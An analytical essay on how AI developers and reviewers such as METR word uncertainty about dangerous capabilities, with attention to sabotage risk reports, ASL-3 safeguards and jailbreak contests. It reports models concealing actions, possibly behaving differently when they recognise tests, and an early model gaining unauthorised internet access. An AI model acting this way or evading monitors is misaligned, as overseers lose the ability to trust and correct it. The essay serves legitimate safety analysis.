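Anthropic explained "ruling out" in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which divided its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A model with the dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test, so failing is evidence of safety, but passing proves little because a harmless model might pass too. A rule-in test is harder to pass, so passing is evidence of danger. Rule-in tests are also harder to run because they usually require trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the ability out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as calling for more evidence.

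The argument for safety is then that a model able to help a novice build a weapon would pass this test, and this model failed, so it could not give that help. The logic is valid, but a capable model might fail because of bad luck or clumsy prompting. A model might also lack the tested skill but still help with a different step, or acquire the skill a few months later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, has a requirement for most of these possibilities. Before treating a model as safely below a capability threshold, Anthropic had to do four things:

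| Requirement | Kind of uncertainty it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Map the likeliest and most damaging routes to harm, and argue that no untested route carries substantial risk | Threat-model uncertainty |
| Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills, and check that the test design did not cause the failures | Transfer uncertainty, in part |
| Show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful results from a version without safety training | Elicitation uncertainty |
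| Forecast informally how much scores will rise before the next round of tests | Forecast uncertainty |

Anthropic assessed its safeguards separately. The policy had no separate requirement for sampling uncertainty, which may help explain the missing error bars in the Opus 4 card. Otherwise, it separated the kinds of uncertainty better than most documents in the field, combining them only when someone had to give a verdict.

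Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was "unlikely" to reach the threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. Anthropic gave no number for "unlikely". On the IPCC's scale the word allows a probability of up to 33%, which can hardly be what Anthropic intended for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's 2023 framework gives no probability either, so neither company said how improbable a capability had to be before it counted as ruled out.

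This gap matters because the same test result can support very different conclusions. Suppose that a model with the dangerous ability passes a rule-out test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 20% of the time. What a developer should believe after the test depends on how probable the ability seemed beforehand, as Bayes' theorem shows:

| Probability of the ability before the test | After a fail | After a pass |
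|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 20% | 3% | 53% |

After a pass, the developer in either row could truthfully say that it cannot rule out the ability, even though the ability is improbable in one row and more likely than not in the other.

### Margins and defaults

Developers have tried to allow for mistakes by setting the trigger below the level that worries them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer", measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It planned to retest after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly missed the trigger in one round should still be below the danger level in the next.

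The autonomy test had its own margin, because Anthropic would count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to do much better. Passing half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10% passes any one task with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and passes at least three of the policy's five sample tasks about 77% of the time. So even with this generous pass rule, the test would miss such a model nearly one time in four. The buffer was meant to allow for such errors.

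The sixfold buffer proved hard to measure. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It also reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and that it had relied on rough ones instead. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason in writing before answering. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be small. By 2025 its policy required a model to be "sufficiently" far below a threshold and did not specify a multiple.

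Because the margin is now a matter of judgement, it matters how a developer treats unclear evidence. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a "substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. This default puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, so a developer that learns nothing from its tests has to add safeguards, whereas the opposite default would let it carry on as before.

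### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. A model meets the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic wrote that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", and called the safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional". It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

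The evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a biological weapon, but also that it made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the uplift trial, Opus 4 was just under the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. It passed the rule-in line on one long virology task and scored 0.72 on another, between the rule-out and rule-in lines.

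A test of virology questions with images could no longer help Anthropic judge whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic had set the threshold at the average expert score of 22.1%, which Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model released under ASL-2, had already exceeded. Once a model that the developer considers safe has exceeded the threshold on a rule-out test, another model doing so is only weak evidence of danger.

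Anthropic was mainly uncertain here about how test results would transfer to real-world uplift. It did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how great a barrier the lack of such skill is. It used what it called a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results, and it had also paid for longer studies of laboratory skill. Anthropic therefore identified some of the missing evidence, though not in the sentence that announced its decision.

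The assessment of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much that decision depended on judgement. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the same two virology tasks, both above the rule-out line, which meant further evidence was needed. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, noting that its scores were below the rule-in line. It also had evidence from specialists, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4, and from the uplift trial, which showed a smaller effect but used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The conclusion may well have been right, but an intermediate score on this test was compatible with "cannot rule out" for one model and "ruled out" for another, so a reader can't infer the results from the phrase.

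Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also gives reasons for the decision besides the test results. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to practice running them. Anthropic added that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. "Cannot rule out" therefore partly meant that the assessment had not finished by the launch date.

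In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the decision as consistent with a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution". But the policy's wording is stronger, requiring Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on its position. Kaplan said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

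### What the safeguards added, and what remained uncertain

The new protections included classifiers, separate AI models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for reports of "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past the protections across many questions. More than 100 security controls guarded against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

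These measures replaced some of the doubt about the model's ability with doubt about the safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get past earlier classifiers to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The company listed reasons for caution, including that the classifiers it released might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. Attackers would also adapt to the new kind of defence, as would the defenders.

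Anthropic's argument also depended on its assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to carry out an attack. Anthropic therefore concentrated on jailbreaks that work repeatedly. But a novice might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought this much less likely but wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view", and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. This is threat-model uncertainty, which even a perfect score in the jailbreaking contest would not have reduced.

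In the same report, Anthropic explained that it offered no probability because the risk of AI helping someone to make such weapons "cannot be quantified" in a way that rests on solid real-world statistics. It therefore read its own standard as largely qualitative, requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. Anthropic conceded that others might read the standard more strictly, for example as a duty to guard against improbable paths too.

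### OpenAI and "definitive evidence"

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use a computer. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said it was the first model the company had classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI defined "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

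This wording resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI said that it lacked proof of danger, while Anthropic said that it lacked proof of safety. Both statements could be true of the same model. OpenAI's wording is less informative because a company could lack definitive evidence of danger about almost any model, including one that nobody suspects of being dangerous. OpenAI showed its concern by deciding to apply the safeguards anyway.

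The phrase also does not identify the reasons for the developer's uncertainty. The threshold concerns what a novice could accomplish in the real world, which no written test could settle, so some of the doubt must be about whether test results carry over to real-world performance. A reader cannot tell how much of the remaining doubt came from small samples, weak elicitation or disagreement about how an attack would work.

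OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, even where the same knowledge has legitimate uses, and by running classifiers and monitors on the model's reasoning at all times. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards also included systems that flag potentially unsafe requests for expert review. It quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

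OpenAI used almost the same sentence when it released GPT-5 the following month. The system card, *GPT-5*, compares the decision with the one about ChatGPT agent and again reports no definitive evidence that the reasoning version of the model could meaningfully help a novice. The repeated wording makes the two decisions easy to compare, but readers can't tell from it whether the evidence or OpenAI's level of concern changed between them.

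### Google's early warnings

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". Google's tests use a lower "alert threshold" to warn that a model is getting close to one. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the first critical capability level for help with cyberattacks, but not the level itself. Google thought a revised model might reach the level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

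Here Google stated that the current model was below the level, and its main uncertainty was whether the next one would reach it. Readers can therefore learn from an alert, but not from "cannot rule out", that the developer has judged the current model to be below the level and is worried about its successors. However, if the tests underestimate what a model can do, one that appears only to have set off an alert may already have reached the level.

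### When models outgrow the tests

In late 2025 and 2026, it became difficult to rule out dangerous capabilities in AI research as well as in weapons. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had a simple way to rule this out. A model that could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours could not replace a researcher either. This worked only while models failed such tasks. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was already within that range, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 was above it. METR's tasks are not Anthropic's, but these results suggest why Anthropic's test was becoming less useful.

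In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In IPCC terms, the finding stayed the same and the confidence went down. Developers rarely report such a change, though it is useful to readers even without a number. With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic had declined to say that the model was below the threshold and treated it as though it were above.

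Anthropic also did much of what crossing this threshold would have required, without concluding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. If a model crossed the threshold, the policy required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February statement.

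Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a full chapter to risk reports and moves its notes on ASLs to an appendix. Later revisions show that the thresholds themselves had been uncertain. The policy had described AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. The difference matters because researchers could become twice as productive without AI advancing twice as fast, for example if they lacked the computing power to test their ideas. In May the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely. More testing could not have resolved either problem, because a developer has to decide exactly what a capability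 is before it can rule that capability out.

For biological weapons, Anthropic used to ask whether a model could help novices, and now asks whether it could replace or speed up experts. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for cyber, the top level of its scale. Under OpenAI's original 2023 definition, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, without human help. It could also do so by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. As with "High" in biology, readers cannot tell from the rating alone whether the developer has shown that a model has such an ability or has only failed to rule it out.

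### Does a decision need a probability?

An obvious objection to "cannot rule out" is that it doesn't specify how probable the danger is or what evidence would settle the matter. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends defining levels by absolute risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. Such a level would specify the severity and likelihood of the outcome, but not the developer's confidence. Someone would also still have to estimate the risk, and Anthropic argued in 2025 that nobody could base such an estimate on solid statistics.

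Defenders of the phrase can reply that a company deciding whether to add safeguards doesn't need the estimate. NTI's *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence, and presents this as a model for other developers. The reasoning is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Let p be the probability that releasing a model without the safeguards leads to a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, and C their cost. On average the safeguards are worth having if

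p × r × L > C.

Suppose safeguards cost $25 million and halve the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. They are worth having if that chance would otherwise be above 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A developer that thinks the chance is between 0.1% and 5% can't give a useful point estimate, but it doesn't need one, because the whole range is above that threshold.

This reply seems right about decisions to add safeguards, at least while they impose little burden, but it is a much weaker defence of saying a capability is "ruled out". Releasing a model without the safeguards makes sense only if p is below one in 10,000, which is a demanding claim. The developer may tolerate a higher probability that the model has the dangerous ability, since a catastrophe also requires somebody to make the attempt and succeed. But it then needs to estimate how likely those further steps are, and it cannot get that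 estimate from a few dozen test questions. Readers have tended to focus most on cases where a company says it is unsure, but the confident verdicts, such as the one that kept Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, depend more heavily on the missing number.

The reply also depends on the stronger safeguards existing. ASL-3 protections were ready when Anthropic needed them, and they added only moderately to the cost of running the model. In May 2025, Anthropic had still not specified the safeguards for the next level up. If a developer cannot rule out a capability and nobody has built the safeguards for it, the developer may have to withhold the model, perhaps at a cost of billions of dollars. C is then so large that the decision could depend on whether p is 0.1% or 5%. The developer would also have a strong financial reason to conclude that it had ruled out the capability.

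## What does "very low but not negligible" risk mean, and how well is it supported?

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can still argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It may have evidence that the model does not pursue harmful goals, or that staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it. The developer makes this argument in a risk report. The report combines results like those in a system card, such as how often a model completed a simulated act of sabotage without alerting a monitor, with everything else the developer knows about the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards.

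Anthropic wrote its pilot report of October 2025 to practise for the written case that its policy would require once a model crossed the threshold for automating research. That case would cover misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they avoided the name "safety case", the engineering term for an argument that a system is safe enough to use, because they wanted to describe how much risk existed without claiming that it was below a limit fixed in advance. Their verdict of "very low but not negligible" is therefore only an estimate of the risk.

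### How Anthropic reached its first verdict

The pilot concerned "sabotage risk", which Anthropic (2025) defined as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out harm in which people's intentions play the central part, such as weapons-making. The main subject was Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. Anthropic made three general claims about it, and METR later gave a verdict on each:

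| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Doubt that Anthropic attached | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Deliberate deception by the model is "very unlikely" to have distorted the evidence | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Anthropic was "not highly confident" that its tests drew out the model's full ability | Mostly agree |
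| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | It may still act badly in rare, isolated situations | Mostly agree |

Anthropic then examined nine routes by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as holding back safety research or distorting a government's decisions. For each, it asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, monitoring, and features of the route itself. The evidence was strongest against routes that require long, careful concealment and weaker against single harmful acts. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to damage its developer, which was also the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

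Anthropic was "moderately confident" about the model's goals and its inability to carry out complex sabotage undetected, but "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment. It defined neither phrase, so a reader can only guess which is stronger. The overall confidence could sensibly be higher than the confidence in each part, because a catastrophe by any one route requires the model to have a dangerous goal, be able to act on it, and escape notice. However, the risks from separate routes accumulate. Nine routes with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each could add up to a total risk of nearly 1%, before counting any route that Anthropic had not thought of.

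The benefit of having several barriers also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three barriers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the barriers share a flaw, and that each barrier fails 60% of the time when they do. Each barrier can still have a 10% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

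All three of Anthropic's claims would be weaker if it had underestimated Opus 4's ability. For example, its evidence about the model's goals would be misleading if Opus 4 were good at hiding them, and Anthropic doubted that it was, partly because the model was generally unreliable at complex work. Anthropic warned more generally that a substantial weakening of any one claim could increase the risk substantially.

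Anthropic gave no probability for "very low", explaining that it did not understand the routes well enough to reach a consensus on a precise estimate. That is a good reason to avoid precision, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave no rough range either. "Very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and "not negligible" rules out only risks that Anthropic would have considered small enough to ignore.

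### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately rates the reasoning behind each claim, the adequacy of the information provided, and how far METR agrees. METR agreed with the overall verdict and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. METR's most serious doubts were about whether Opus 4 could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

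To do that deliberately, a model has to recognise the tests. Anthropic expected Opus 4 to reveal this recognition in the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic found clear signs of it in about 5% of the conversations that an automated auditor had produced, and saw no significant change in behaviour in those conversations. METR objected that a model might learn in training to recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the true rate could be higher than 5%. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and recognising a test may be a simple task.

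For example, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never in those it recognises as tests, and that an auditor runs 1,000 test conversations. If the model recognises 5% of them, the auditor should see about ten cases of misbehaviour and will almost certainly see at least one. If it recognises 95%, the auditor has about a 60% chance of seeing none. A clean result is strong evidence of good behaviour in the first case but weak evidence in the second, and the auditor may not know which case applies. This is a form of elicitation uncertainty that affects behaviour as well as ability, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce it.

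METR's questions also exposed a weakness in using the model's written reasoning as evidence. If training rewards a model for keeping undesirable thoughts out of its reasoning, the text may show no such thoughts for that reason alone. Anthropic initially told METR that this pressure on Opus 4 had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It attributed the error to internal miscommunication and said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

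Anthropic was partly reassured by exercises in which auditors found misbehaviour that colleagues had planted in a model. METR thought these exercises gave little evidence that auditors would find subtle or rare problems, because the planted behaviour was common, broad and easy to trigger. This only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, since experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4 still made serious hidden misalignment seem unlikely.

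Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team also reviewed the report. Bowman and colleagues report that both sets of reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of the evidence and argument. The authors largely agreed with the criticisms and chose to publish before settling the remaining disputes. The reviews had already led to substantial changes in the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the published version.

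### The same verdict on a more capable model

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and again called it "very low but not negligible", but its argument had changed. It could no longer argue that the model became unreliable after tens of minutes, since METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic now argued that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason without showing it and to carry out complex long-term plans, and that these limits, together with monitoring and security, would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

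If the model's limitations provide less reassurance than before, the risk should be higher, unless the other evidence has improved enough to compensate. The unchanged wording doesn't show which happened, because "very low" could describe both the original risk and one ten times higher.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the verdict but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR marked its own view of this claim as "uncertain". It wanted a deeper study of whether the model recognised tests, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR also found very little evidence that set an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR did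 not expect to detect worrying new abilities reliably.

METR could still agree with the verdict because it had evidence of its own. It had tested the model, and by its review in March, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model.

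A few weeks without a visible incident are more reassuring if a dangerous model would probably have caused one by then. Suppose a reviewer initially estimates a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would have had a 90% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 1% when none occurs. If that chance was only 30%, the estimate should fall to about 7%. A misaligned model that was waiting for a better opportunity might cause no incident at all. Anthropic had raised this possibility in the pilot, but dismissed it for Opus 4 because it would require implausibly strong awareness and reasoning.

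Somebody must also notice the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic missed the case when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

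This discovery does not contradict METR's remark in March, which was about public use. But the company best placed to find the incident did not notice it for about seven months, so "no known incidents" is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if developers found such cases quickly.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting its support

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on catastrophes that could follow if AI models automated research and development. According to METR, the company argued that this risk was "very low" for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

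The section cited a survey of employees about their use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger sample would reduce the sampling uncertainty but would not fix the questions. METR also questioned the threat model, because AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and Anthropic had overlooked that possibility in its argument.

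If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This is consistent with METR's earlier reviews, in which it defined agreement by whether evidence "in this report or from other sources" strongly supported a claim. METR's agreement therefore does not necessarily mean that it found the developer's argument convincing.

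In the IPCC's terms, the two organisations agreed on the likelihood but disagreed about how much confidence Anthropic's evidence could justify. A poor argument matters even if its conclusion is true, because a developer will use similar methods on its next model. A survey with too few participants does not make Opus 4.6 more dangerous, but the developer needs methods that would give a different answer if the danger were greater.

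Anthropic planned revisions in response to both of METR's spring reviews. METR (2026) reviewed a new version of the sabotage report, dated 3 March. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR took the expected changes to the automation section into account but still found the support for the automation verdict inadequate. In both cases, METR published the original and updated reviews side by side and recommended reading the original. The original reviews are the better guide to how well Anthropic could assess the risk before outsiders pointed out its mistakes.

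### How "very low" became "low"

The rating first changed in April 2026, when Anthropic judged the risk from a newer model to be "very low, but higher than for" its predecessors. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions while trying to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this tendency significantly raised the risk of serious harm. Unlike with the repeated "very low but not negligible", readers could at least tell from the new wording which way Anthropic's assessment had changed.

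The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low", so the change seems to reflect lower confidence as well as a higher estimate of the danger. Because the headline rating is still a single word, it doesn't show how much riskier "low" is than "very low", or how much of the change comes from lower confidence.

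Until then, "low" and "very low" had looked interchangeable. METR's 2025 review used "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in the body. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the February verdict on Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible", omitting "very". Six months later, "low" and "very low" were separate official ratings.

Published accounts conflict on whether the rating for automated research changed. METR described the February rating as "very low", and Webull reports that the August rating was "low", with less confidence than before because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. But a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating "stays at" low.

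The same commentary notes a retrospective change to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, made after Anthropic discovered that filters meant to block help with such weapons had not been running on some conversations for eleven months. The Next Web dates this gap from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was open the whole time Anthropic was preparing its February report. Uncertainty about safeguards therefore includes whether they are running. Even a perfect estimate of how well the filters worked when running would have overstated the protection they gave.

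The argument about misalignment in the August report has eight main claims, many with a likelihood term in the heading. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was both unknown and pervasive, meaning present across most situations. Four narrower claims support this one:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
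| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Four modest judgements can support a stronger one if they are independent enough. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what someone with no initial view either way would conclude from that source alone. If the four sources are independent, combining them with Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 2%. If they all repeat the same information, the probability stays at 20%, which the IPCC would not call "very unlikely". The right figure is probably somewhere between the two. For example, Anthropic's experience with earlier models is less reassuring if its assessments of those models had the same blind spots.

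In other respects, the August report separates different kinds of uncertainty better than the pilot's summary did, although it then sums them all up in the single word "low". Anthropic made separate claims about whether its safeguards would prevent harm and whether it had considered the right threats. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

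METR's best guess was again that the misalignment rating was right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. The last criticism is the most damaging, because a method that cannot detect high risk gives little reason to believe a low rating. Limited capabilities supported the rating for the models of July 2026, but that support will weaken with each more capable successor.

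In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said that its models had not met the threshold for additional safeguards, so the two agreed about the present level of risk but not about whether it was time to act.

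| Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Agrees | Adequate overall, overconfident in places |
| Sabotage, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agrees | Several weak subclaims |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agrees | Inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Agrees, as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
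| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Agrees | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR expressed agreement in all five reviews, but most of the later ones also contain a more serious reservation, shown in the last column. METR's access and the depth of its work varied, so the entries are not grades on a common scale.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR reached these verdicts partly on evidence that Anthropic had not published. In 2025, Anthropic removed details of its training methods and internal research from the public report, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of misuse. METR read the full version and considered the redactions reasonable. The only redactions that affected its conclusions concerned how much more computation Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR relied on this information when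 it agreed that the verdict also covered Opus 4.1, although it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computation. It had also hoped to check Anthropic's answers against interviews with employees, but managed to interview only one.

Private evidence can make a model look safer while making the report about it look less reliable. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic told it about flaws in a test of covert sabotage and said that the model was probably less capable than the published scores suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report contained errors.

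In October 2026, examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight", relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and no way to discover the mistake.

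One of the August disclosures also affects how far the tests can be trusted. According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. The same kind of pressure had complicated the evidence about Opus 4, and outsiders need to know about it before they treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of its thinking.

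The terms of review also limit what outsiders learn. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more private data and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR gave a similar assurance about the four companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Readers can learn from such statements how much the hidden evidence affected the verdict, even when they cannot learn what it was.

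Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not enough. Writing in a personal capacity, she says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR withheld its own prompts and code from one investigation. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to trust its judgement as well as the developer's.

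## How do government institutes qualify their findings?

Governments publish findings about dangerous AI in two different styles. Intelligence analysts judge how likely an event is and express this in words with fixed meanings. Their information is often incomplete or secret, so they may not show any data. Testers, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set a model a task and report how often it succeeds and under what conditions. They usually don't estimate how likely an event is.

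### The probability yardstick

When British intelligence analysts call an event "unlikely", they mean that its probability is about 25% to 35%. The term belongs to the probability yardstick, a seven-part scale set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
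| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

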